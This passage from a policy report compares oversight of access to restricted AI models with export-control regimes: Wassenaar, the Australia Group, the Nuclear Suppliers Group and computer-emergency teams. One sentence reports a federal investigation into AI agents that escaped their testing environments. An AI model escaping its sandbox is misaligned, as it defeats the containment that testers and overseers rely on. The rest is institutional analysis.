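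None of the four layers concerns who may use a restricted model. An auditor could examine a company's access decisions, but only if the company included them in the audit. The board committee would count as a forum in Bovens's sense, but it is part of the company, and a refused applicant has no way to put a case to it.

The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, the measures might later become law. Amodei said at the meeting that how to address the risks was still under discussion. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the dangers. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, was more sympathetic and saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate,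 including in safety.

Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. On 4 October he instead named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force": Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among those the Force will consult. This could give people outside the AI industry someone to complain to. But the Force has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The appointments did not change the accord's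 terms or add any signatories.

Ferguson is in an awkward position because he helps to coordinate the government's relations with OpenAI and Anthropic while his commission investigates them. The investigation, which also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments. But the commission can legally demand documents, so its investigation may produce more answers than the accord does.

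### Five questions for the government

De Mooy published her five questions in August as a test of whatever framework emerged. She wanted a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress to be able to answer them. The table compares them with the order and the later public documents.

| De Mooy's question | What the public documents contain | Do they answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model "covered"? | Its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold; the NSA director decides | Partly; a developer cannot predict the result |
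| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners; no rules on starting the clock, extending it or ending the review | Partly |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | The developer and the government select partners together; no eligibility criteria | They name the deciders, but not the criteria |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | No appeal; the order creates no rights that a court could enforce against the government | No, although a developer may decline to take part |
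| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish anything about reviews | No |

The case for classification is strongest on the first question. Attackers would learn from a published benchmark which abilities the government fears most, and perhaps which it has not thought to test. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret and that a security review before release is reasonable.

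De Mooy draws on export controls, where the government has for decades published simple thresholds while classifying its methods of assessment. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length, in bits, that brought its product under the rules. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. US proposals have set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer knows this figure before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. More efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a little additional training can make a finished model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models get a closer, partly classified examination.

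That division seems sensible. The case for secrecy is weak on the other questions, because an attacker learns almost nothing from the rule for extending a review, or from a statement that water companies have priority over advertising agencies. De Mooy asks for yearly unclassified figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. The government is moving away from this kind of disclosure. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

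De Mooy's most contestable proposal would let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from delaying a product indefinitely by doing nothing. But a developer could also release a dangerous model before an overworked agency had finished testing it, so the period would have to be long enough for difficult cases.

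The five questions leave out what an excluded organisation can do about a mistaken decision. The one on mistaken decisions covers only developers, although the organisations that the government leaves off the list probably outnumber them many times over. A developer at least negotiates with officials and can threaten to leave the scheme, but a regional hospital group that never hears why it lacks access can do neither.

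## How do the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group keep watch on their own members?

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members could veto one another's sales, but in the 1980s the committee had only 14 staff and no power to punish anyone, so it depended on each government to police its own companies. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with eight machines for milling ship propellers, which the US government believed made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

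CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor, closed in March 1994. Wassenaar's *Basic Documents* (2015) explain that CoCom's members no longer considered its East-West focus appropriate. Russia, Poland and Hungary were among Wassenaar's founders. Western governments were very unlikely to let Russia veto their arms sales, and Wassenaar left every export decision to the exporting state, as the Australia Group already did.

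Members of both groups watch one another mainly by exchanging denial notices. Nobody inspects a member's licensing office, so the system works only if governments report honestly and soon enough.

### Entry rules and secretariats

When a state applies to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, members consider whether it makes or exports arms or industrial equipment, adheres to the main weapons treaties and has "fully effective export controls". The Australia Group has similar criteria, but Brockmann notes that an applicant must meet all of them.

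Practice has been looser. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the four supplier groups in 2002. According to its report, *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no working controls on dual-use goods until June 2000. US officials thought Russia still lacked an effective system in 2002, six years after it joined. Some officials said it was better to have Russia inside, where other members could influence it. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but it meant members shared confidential reports with a government whose controls they did not trust.

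An application to the Australia Group begins with an expression of interest. Members then use a silence procedure to decide whether to open formal proceedings, which means the proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The applicant sends details of its laws and policies only after the proposal passes. This saves a state from preparing a long application that has no chance, but it also lets a single member block a candidate before anyone has examined its export controls. All members must then agree to admit the state. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007.

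Both groups also make their other decisions by consensus. Wassenaar's founding document has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and adding one would require the consent of the member the others wanted to remove.

Neither secretariat polices the members. Wassenaar's is a small office in Vienna, and the Australia Group's officials mostly handle administration and contacts with other governments. The Australia Group does hold a regular meeting where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers compare cases. In 2002 it was the only one of the four groups that tried to check whether members had put its latest list changes into national law, but it did not record how long they took.

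Such delays matter because a buyer can go to whichever member is slowest. The European Union adopted Wassenaar's December 2000 changes within three months, but the United States took 15 months to adopt them all.

Wassenaar and the Australia Group both publish their control lists and a statement after each plenary. Wassenaar's members must treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications and keep secret any use they make of it. Outsiders can therefore read what the members control, but not how any member applies the controls. Wassenaar also publishes much practical guidance for governments and exporters. The Australia Group publishes very little, and Brockmann recommends that it release the guidance it already has.

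### One refused export in each group

Suppose states A and B belong to both groups, and both groups list a certain piece of dual-use equipment. A company in a country outside both groups orders the equipment from a manufacturer in A. The government of A refuses the export licence because it suspects the equipment will end up in a weapons programme. The company then places the same order in B. The table shows what each group expects of the two governments, based on the groups' documents and on GAO's account of their practice in 2002.

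| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| What A reports | For "sensitive" items, each refusal, with the buyer, the end user, the stated use and the reason; for other dual-use items, only totals twice a year | Refusals of listed items |
| A's deadline | For sensitive items, preferably 30 days after the refusal and at most 60 | None in 2002 |
| What B must do before approving | Nothing | Consult A |
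| Whom B must tell after approving | All members, preferably within 30 days and at most 60, if A refused an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item in the past three years | Nobody, under the practice of 2002 |
| Can B approve if A objects? | Yes | Yes, once it has consulted A |

The Wassenaar deadlines leave a determined buyer plenty of time to try another member. If member A refuses to export a sensitive item on 1 March, it may wait until 30 April to tell the others, and member B could approve the same order before then without knowing about the refusal. If B knows and still approves the order on 1 May, it has until 30 June to notify the members, by which time the equipment may have left the country. The chair of one of the groups told GAO that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to find another supplier.

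A Wassenaar member may approve an export that another member has refused, as long as it reports the approval afterwards. This duty to report covers only the sensitive part of the dual-use list, and GAO calculated that about three quarters of the items on the list were outside that part. For those items, members learn how many licences another member refused for a destination, but not the names of the buyers.

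The Australia Group's duty to consult is more useful because it comes before the sale. Another member can tell the one considering the sale what it knows about the buyer, and the member considering the sale may have evidence that the purchase is legitimate. That member still decides, but an official who approves the sale after hearing a warning will find it much harder to plead ignorance later.

The Australia Group's rule also has gaps. It applies to equipment only if the specifications are the same or similar and the consignee (the party receiving the goods) is the same. A buyer who reorders through a sister company might fall outside the rule, although a careful official would probably still ask A. The duty to ask A ends when A's refusal expires or A withdraws it.

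Refusals under "catch-all" powers do not count either. These powers let a government stop the export of unlisted goods if it suspects that the buyer will use them for weapons. The group encourages members to share such refusals, but B need not consult anyone before selling the same goods. The rule therefore gives least protection against a buyer who deliberately chooses equipment just below the listed specifications.

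### How well members report

GAO found that Wassenaar members sent only about 36% of their denial notices on time between 1997 and 2001. The Arrangement's secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until it had finished entering notices into a new database, so the exact figure is uncertain. GAO could not measure delays in the other three groups because the groups set no deadlines and members recorded dates in different ways.

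Missing notices were probably a bigger problem than late ones. Depending on the group, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries sent 66% of the 951 notices across the four groups. Officials suggested that some members receive few applications for listed goods, which is plausible for a small country with little industry. But a 2000 analysis for one of the groups had recommended finding out why members sent so few notices, and GAO saw no sign that anyone had done so.

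Australia, France and Japan, among others, informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they were likely to be refused. This spares the exporter some trouble, but without a formal refusal other members receive no notice, and the buyer still has a clean record when it approaches one of them.

Between 1996 and 2002 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's lists, to destinations such as China, India and Syria, and reported none of the refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department argued that it did not have to report the refusals because the reasons for them were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed and said that members should report every refusal of a listed item. The department's records also showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the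 27 cases for chemical or biological weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why these had gone unreported.

GAO could find the 27 cases because it could compare American licensing records with what the group had received. It had no access to other governments' records. Since the United States had reported more refusals than most members, there is little reason to assume that the others had fewer gaps.

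These figures are more than twenty years old, and some of the causes may have disappeared. GAO's data predate most Wassenaar members' access to the group's electronic system, which lets a government post a refusal almost as soon as it makes one. The Australia Group was still delivering notices on paper. When GAO asked the State Department for documents, officials retrieved those in electronic systems within minutes but took six months to retrieve those in paper files.

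GAO's count appears to be the fullest public one. Brockmann's 2025 study of the Australia Group covers its meetings, membership, public communication and relations with other states, but does not measure how promptly or completely members report. Members of both groups may report much better now than they did in 2002, but nobody outside the groups can tell. The groups could settle the question by publishing two or three totals a year.

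### What reports can and cannot detect

Denial notices are good at exposing a buyer who goes from one member to another. If three governments report the same trading company within a year, a fourth has good reason to look closely at the company's order. The notices also help reveal slower patterns, such as a country collecting the parts of a production line from several suppliers. They can do this even if reporting is incomplete, because a single notice can alert the next official.

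The two groups are much worse at exposing a member that breaks its commitments. To detect undercutting, other governments need to know what a member has approved. Only Wassenaar collected information on approvals, and US officials told GAO that its twice-yearly totals were too general to show whether a member had undercut another or who had received the goods. An Australia Group member that ignores its duty to consult is unlikely to report itself. One State Department official described the members as "self-policing" and said the policy rested on trust.

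Even perfect reporting would miss some failures. A buyer may lie about the intended use or divert the goods after delivery, and no denial notice will show it because no government refused a licence. Smuggling without a licence leaves no licensing record either. Governments learn of such cases from customs seizures, intelligence or informants. Several officials pointed out to GAO that it can be impossible to tell whether a government knew about an illegal shipment from its territory.

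A member that suspects another usually complains in private. Besides its complaints to Russia, the United States sent at least 34 diplomatic notes between 1998 and 2002 asking 11 members of the four groups whether planned exports were consistent with their commitments. The State Department could not tell GAO in every case whether the sale had gone ahead, so the United States had no full record of whether its complaints worked.

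Wassenaar members also agree to assess regularly how well the Arrangement functions. Their 1999 review produced many proposals for improvement but, according to GAO, did not evaluate whether the Arrangement was effective. That would be hard to judge, since a government that fails to acquire a weapon may have been stopped by export controls, sanctions, lack of money or a change of mind.

### Russia's veto and the parallel controls

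Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but not to the Australia Group. Before 2002, Russia had already obstructed proposals in the groups it belonged to, including one for more detailed denial notices. One government told GAO that consensus was easier in the Australia Group because Russia was absent. US officials said that having a veto also helped them block proposals they disliked.

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its vetoes made agreement at Wassenaar much harder. In 2022 and 2023 the members agreed on little beyond minor and editorial changes. Western countries had by then imposed extensive export restrictions on Russia, so it was helping to decide on controls that would probably apply to itself.

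The other members could not easily remove it, though the United States and its allies reportedly explored ways to do so. Instead, many adopted the blocked controls on their own. Spain restricted quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, the basic units of such machines, if their error rates were low enough. The Netherlands restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Britain, Canada and others introduced closely matching rules in 2024.

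This got round the veto, but it made the controls harder for outsiders to question. The threshold of 34 qubits puzzled scientists, and the British government cited national security and would not elaborate. Wassenaar's reporting duties apply to items on the common lists, so they also do not cover the parallel controls. If Spain refuses to export a quantum computer that is only on national lists, Wassenaar's rules do not require it to tell the Netherlands. The states concerned may have agreed privately to tell one another, but outsiders could not check this.

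The Arrangement still functions in part. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites. They also removed from the control lists some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that no longer had military significance. The statement lists Russia among the 42 members but does not mention the dispute or any blocked proposal.

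The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that a September update to the EU's export controls included both the supplier groups' 2025 decisions and "additional commitments" that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new entries cover certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits. The phrase "additional commitments" suggests that some members are using the Arrangement's meetings to coordinate controls that not all 42 members support.

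Brockmann worries that as governments create more forums, they will have fewer technical experts to send to each, because the number of experts is limited. Another worry is that the wording of national controls may diverge over time, which would bring back the differences that buyers exploit.

Russia's absence has helped the Australia Group only to a limited extent. The group has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other supplier groups, but it has had no major reform in ten years, and some analysts had expected more from such like-minded members. Removing one obstructive state from Wassenaar would probably make its list more current but not improve its members' reporting.

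### How outsiders corrected the control on hacking tools

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added controls on internet surveillance systems and on "intrusion software", meaning software designed to defeat a computer's defences and extract data from it. They wanted to stop Western companies from selling spying tools to governments that abuse human rights, an aim few people objected to.

The members had written the control too broadly. It covered the tools used to create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and also the technical knowledge needed to develop it. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and may write a short program to demonstrate this. Sending that explanation to a manufacturer in another country could count as exporting controlled technology. The researcher might therefore have needed a government licence before warning the manufacturer,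 and attackers could have kept using the flaw in the meantime.

European governments put the control into law without much public argument. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments from security companies and researchers. Google said the proposal would make the world less secure. Critics pointed out that the rule could hamper authorised attack testing, the sharing of information about threats, and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

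The Commerce Department did not adopt the draft, and the US government returned to Wassenaar with outside security experts to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, while cyber incident response covers sharing information needed to deal with an attack. Selling the same information to a spyware company is still controlled.

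The critics succeeded, despite having no right to address the Wassenaar plenary, because the United States had a public procedure for making regulations and enough influence to reopen the question. GAO had noted in 2002 that the United States took longer than other members to adopt new controls, partly because it explained each change in its regulations while some members just copied the agreed text. The slower procedure gave outsiders a chance to find the mistake.

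This was still an uncertain way to correct a flawed control. The exemptions came four years after the original control on hacking tools, and every member had to accept the new wording. The people affected also had unusually strong support, including from large American companies. A university laboratory in a non-member state with a similar complaint about a chemical control would have had no ministry to raise it at the plenary. Members can still agree to drop outdated entries, as they did in 2025, but a dispute over hacking tools would be much harder to settle with Russia today.

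### The charge that the Australia Group discriminates

Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned states have long argued that the Australia Group discriminates against countries that have joined the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up these weapons and accepts inspections of its chemical industry. In return, under Article XI, members agree not to keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention make a similar promise of cooperation in Article X. The critics ask why a treaty member in good standing should then face extra controls from a private group it had no part in creating.

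The Australia Group's lists go further than the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2002 they included 20 chemicals that the convention did not name individually, although it covered some of their chemical families. They also cover production equipment, which the convention's lists do not. The group's extension of its controls to biological weapons in 1991 added to disputes in the negotiations over how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and arguments over Article X of that convention continue.

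The group replies that the treaties also forbid their members to help anyone acquire such weapons, and that a government cannot keep this promise without checking what its companies export. An anniversary booklet from the Australia Group (2007) says coordinated export controls are a way for members to meet their treaty obligations "to the fullest extent possible", and that members want to expand peaceful trade. In a June 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the members called their licensing "non-discriminatory" and said it allowed legitimate trade to grow without fear that the goods would be misused.

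Both sides have a point. The treaties clearly allow some export controls, and joining them does not alone prove that a government is keeping its word. Iraq had already signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical weapons when it used them against Iran. Iran is an awkward opponent for the group because it was a victim of the trade the group set out to stop, and its purchases are now among those that members examine most closely.

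"Non-discriminatory" can mean that every application faces the same test, or that similar countries get similar results. The guidelines come fairly close to the first meaning. They name no target countries, and they list the buyer's record, the stated use and the recipient state's own export controls as factors governments should consider. But each government may offer faster licensing to destinations it judges to have "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials. Whether this treats similar countries alike depends on judgements the members keep secret. Figures on applications and refusals by destination would allow a partial test, although a high refusal rate might reflect real risk as well as bias.

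UN Security Council Resolution 1540 strengthened the Australia Group's position in 2004 by obliging all states to have effective export controls. Most countries that introduced controls afterwards drew on the group's lists, either directly or by copying the EU's. This greatly weakens the argument that export controls are illegitimate in themselves, but it also means that many governments now apply lists they have no vote on.

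A state outside the group can become an "adherent" by declaring that it will follow the group's guidelines and lists. The group does not have to approve the declaration and does not check compliance. Kazakhstan became the first adherent in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. Adherents receive briefings and help but do not take part in decisions, and Brockmann suggests that some governments see the status as second-class membership. Despite being an adherent, Kazakhstan voted for all three of China's UN resolutions against "undue" restrictions on peaceful technology.

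## How did the Nuclear Suppliers Group respond to complaints of secrecy and favouritism?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published its rules since 1978 and explained them at length since 1997, but it has not let outsiders challenge its decisions. The outcomes of its three best-known disputes all depended on what its most powerful members wanted. The group's 48 member governments agree on conditions for exporting reactors, nuclear fuel and related equipment.

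### From the London meetings to published guidelines

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used American heavy water, which helps sustain the nuclear reaction. India called the test a peaceful explosion. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) reports that the agreement with Canada may have permitted such an explosion, but that declassified documents show the agreement with the United States did not.

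The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had come into force four years earlier. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and exporters may sell them nuclear goods only under safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A committee of supplier countries was already working out which goods the treaty covered. But neither India nor France, a major supplier, had joined the treaty.

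In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union met five other suppliers in London: Britain, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan. The meetings were secret, and outsiders called the group the London Club. Eight more governments had joined by the end of 1977.

The rules themselves did not stay secret for long. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1978), a law journal's reprint of the guidelines, records that the governments wrote to the IAEA on 11 January 1978. The agency published the guidelines the next month as information circular INFCIRC/254. The IAEA acted only as publisher, so its other member states had no say in the rules.

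The guidelines contained a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. Buyers also had to protect nuclear material from theft and accept limits on passing it to other countries. A government that wanted a reactor could now read what a supplier would ask of it, but the members did not publish their discussions, their exchanges about suspicious buyers or their reasons for refusing a sale.

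The group did not meet again until 1991. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses newly released archives to argue that the group was incomplete in the 1970s and began to work properly only in the 1990s. By then Iraq, an NPT member, had bought unlisted dual-use equipment for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the group added denial notices and a second set of guidelines, which covered dual-use goods. Members also agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all its nuclear activities.

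### What outsiders learned from the openness measures

NPT members called for more openness about nuclear export controls at their 1995 conference. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) set up a working group the following year, and in September 1997 the IAEA published the suppliers' paper on the NSG's origins and activities as INFCIRC/539. The NSG then held public seminars in Vienna in October 1997 and New York in April 1999, and launched a website in 2002. It has revised the paper nine times, most recently as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

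| Subject | What INFCIRC/254 made public in 1978 | What later measures added | What members still keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export conditions | The guidelines and trigger list | The history and purpose of the rules; advice on applying them | How a member judged a particular buyer |
| Refusals | Nothing | General claims without figures | How many there are, whom they affect and why |
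| New members | Nothing about how to join | Five factors that members should consider | Who objects to an applicant, and on what grounds |
| Internal work | Very little | The group's committees, who runs them and what they discuss | Records of meetings and reports from members |

The most useful additions were the membership factors and the seminars, where governments and non-governmental organisations could question the suppliers in person. They could not do this with a published circular. Like the Australia Group's regional dialogues, however, the seminars did not oblige the suppliers to change anything.

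The most serious omission is the number of refusals. The IAEA document states that members have refused listed goods to "few" NPT countries, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If true, this is a strong answer to the charge of discrimination. But without figures, a country that suspects it has had more refusals than its neighbours cannot check.

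The group is much more open about technical matters. In 2025, for example, members widened the control on turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, to include those that work with helium (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The group posts such changes on its website after each plenary and sends them to the IAEA for formal publication every three years. Each government may choose which publication to act on. Changes agreed in 2023 reached the IAEA's lists only in April 2026, so two members could have applied different rules for more than two years without either breaking a commitment.

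Outsiders often learn the result of a discussion but not the reasoning. In May 2026, Ambassador Francisco Tropepi told the NPT conference that a five-year review of enrichment technology had found no need to change the relevant guideline (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, if taken further, in bombs. He did not explain why the members had reached that view, but he invited delegations to a side event about the group's work.

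The group's public statements have become less informative about membership. According to NDTV, the 2016 plenary statement said members would keep discussing the participation of countries outside the NPT. Hibbs found that later statements still briefly mentioned that members were considering applications. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), issued after the July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, has four paragraphs and does not mention India, Pakistan or any application. In June 2026 the chair's page on the group's website displayed the message "More information soon."

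The NPT conferences have come closer than anything else to holding the group to account. A committee at the 1990 conference recommended full-scope safeguards, and the suppliers adopted them two years later. The 1995 conference asked for openness, and the suppliers provided some. However, the suppliers make up about a quarter of the treaty's members, including the most powerful. When they later made an exception to the rule on full-scope safeguards, the conference had no power to stop them.

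### The exemption for India in 2008

The 1992 rule applied to India. The NPT recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India formally counts as a country without nuclear weapons. It did not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites, so members could not sell it reactors or fuel.

The United States had pressed for this rule, but in the 2000s it asked for an exception for India. India had agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian sites to IAEA inspectors. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the group's guidelines and help limit the spread of enrichment technology. Supporters could argue that India would never give up its weapons, and that some inspections were better than none. The United States also wanted a strong India as a counterweight to China, which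 was a poor reason to change an export-control rule.

Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, thought the proposal had too few conditions. Another objection, on principle, was that India would get civilian technology and keep its weapons, while most NPT members had given up the option of nuclear weapons and accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites to get that technology. The exemption also went against a principle endorsed at the 1995 NPT conference by far more countries than belonged to the group, that new supplies should require full-scope safeguards.

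A meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. Two weeks later, after three days of intense American diplomacy, the members adopted the exemption by consensus. It allows them to export listed goods to India for civilian sites under IAEA safeguards. They must tell one another which sales they approve and consult regularly about how the arrangement is working.

According to the IAEA document, members have done this at every regular meeting since, but they have not published the reports. If India broke its promises, the members could call a meeting, but they would need consensus to withdraw the exemption. For that reason, Hibbs considers the risk of withdrawal minimal. The consensus rule, which made the exemption hard to grant, now protects it because a single member friendly to India can block its withdrawal.

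A country that believed the exemption was unfair had nowhere to take its complaint, because the guidelines are not legally binding and the group has no tribunal or even a formal secretariat. The five doubtful governments could have blocked the decision, but only by openly defying the United States, which makes a veto less useful to a small country than the written rule suggests.

The exemption permits sales to India but does not require them. Australia, a member with large uranium reserves, agreed to sell uranium to India only in July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026). India has also struggled to get new American and French reactors built. Officials in the supplying countries told Hibbs that the main obstacle was India's law on who pays after a nuclear accident.

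### The deadlock over India's and Pakistan's applications

India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016. The members had agreed on five factors for judging applicants in 2001.

- The applicant can supply listed goods, or such goods pass through its territory.
- It follows the group's guidelines.
- Its national law puts those guidelines into effect.
- It belongs to the NPT, a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons or an equivalent agreement, and fully complies with it.
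- It supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Neither India nor Pakistan belongs to the NPT, but the group's members need only "consider" the five factors, "among others". Governments can therefore cite the treaty to refuse India, or admit it on the grounds that treaty membership was never a strict requirement. France is a partial precedent, since it helped to found the group but joined the NPT only in 1992. However, France could join the treaty as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, whereas India and Pakistan would have to give up their weapons.

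India wants members to judge it on its own record. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined the other three supplier groups, partly to strengthen its case. Pakistan, with China's support, wants one set of criteria for every country outside the treaty. At the 2016 plenary, the Chinese official Wang Qun said that members first had to settle how to treat such countries in general, according to a Reuters report on ARY News. The principle is reasonable, but it also suited China, an ally of Pakistan and a rival of India.

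Many members have doubts about both applicants, India and Pakistan, which spent decades getting around the group's controls. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that its leading nuclear procurement agent, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan also has little experience of administering nuclear trade controls. An official from one member government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside the other supplier groups. The official could not give details because all four groups have confidentiality rules, so it is hard for India to defend itself against the full complaint.

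Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that would let India in and could apply to later candidates. One member objected to the procedure, and others suspected that the criteria favoured India over Pakistan. The order of admission matters because whichever country joined first could veto the other. Members could make the first country promise not to block the second, but that would weaken the consensus rule for the sake of one case.

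The group has made no membership decisions since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia are now waiting alongside India and Pakistan. Batool (2023), in *Player or pawn?*, reports that the 2022 and 2023 plenaries both ended without a decision on India or Pakistan. In July 2025, nine years after India applied, its government told parliament that the application was still under consideration. According to *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (India's Department of Atomic Energy, 2025), the government had "gathered" informally that no member explicitly opposed India, although some had raised "procedural objections" because it is outside the NPT.

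India's bid was still open in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* presented this as support, but the phrase does not commit Slovakia to anything. Hibbs reports that some governments officially support India in principle but do not favour admitting it now. Confidential meetings make it easy for these governments to please India in public and let China take the blame for the deadlock. According to some accounts, China alone blocked India at the 2016 meeting, but outsiders cannot verify this.

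The deadlock hurts Pakistan more than India. India already has most of the trading benefits of membership through its exemption, and mainly lacks a say in future rules. Pakistan has no exemption, so it still faces the 1992 rule when it tries to buy from most suppliers.

Some critics want the group to write clear criteria for admitting countries outside the NPT. South Asian Voices' *Criteria Based Approach Will Not Help Pakistan Join NSG* argues that members would still need consensus on whether an applicant had met them. It cites Kazakhstan, which claimed to meet all the Australia Group's published criteria but was not admitted. Clear criteria would still be of some use if members also had to tell an applicant which one it had failed. The applicant could then correct the problem or dispute the facts, even if nobody could overrule the members.

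### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004 and has continued to supply power reactors to Pakistan, including at Chashma in Punjab province. Pakistan, like India, does not accept full-scope safeguards. The 1992 rule bars new supplies to countries without such safeguards, but it exempts agreements that a supplier made before the rule applied to it. The exception is sensible, because a supplier that abandoned a half-built reactor would be breaking a contract it had made in good faith.

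According to Hibbs, who examined the dispute in a 2011 study for the Carnegie Endowment, China claims that it concluded the supply agreements for all these reactors before 1992. Many other members have expressed reservations or objected. If a single old agreement can cover reactors that China was still exporting more than thirty years later, the exception could last indefinitely. But the rule sets no date by which a supplier must complete an old agreement, and before 1992 it was acceptable to sell reactors with safeguards that covered only the individual sale.

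The main question is what China and Pakistan agreed to, and when. The suppliers have no procedure for examining the agreements and deciding whether they covered each reactor, as a court could have done, and they do not take collective decisions about a member's exports. Any consensus to condemn China would also have needed China's consent. China kept exporting despite continued objections from the other members.

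Russia also invoked a safety exception when it supplied fuel for an Indian power plant after 1992. It argued that the plant would be less safe without the fuel, and dismissed the objections. The exception has an obvious purpose, but here too the seller decided whether its own sale qualified.

The exemption for India probably made it harder to press China over its sales to Pakistan, because members had already set aside the full-scope rule for one country outside the NPT. But the United States had asked the group for permission, and the exemption has published conditions. China maintained that it did not need permission, so its sales went ahead without comparable published terms.

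## How do computer-emergency teams admit, trust and suspend one another?

Computer-emergency teams admit newcomers largely because existing members vouch for them, and share secrets under labels that nobody can enforce. This informal system has worked well for a fast-growing community whose members need one another's help, but less well when international politics is involved. FIRST, the teams' global association, suspended members in 2019 because of US export law and in 2022 because of the countries they came from.

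### From the Morris worm to FIRST

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, helps a defined group of users prevent and deal with break-ins, malicious software and other security incidents. A bank's team looks after the bank, while a national team may serve a whole country. After an attack, the team works out what happened, advises users on how to contain it and warns other teams whose users may be attacked next. Many manufacturers have a similar team that handles flaws in their own products.

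In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected some computers so many times that they could do no other work. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. Experts at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to reach everyone who needed the instructions. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety and could no longer receive e-mail.

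Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave people one place to report incidents and get advice. Other organisations set up their own teams, but these had trouble working together. Teams in different time zones struggled to coordinate when another worm spread through a network used by NASA in October 1989.

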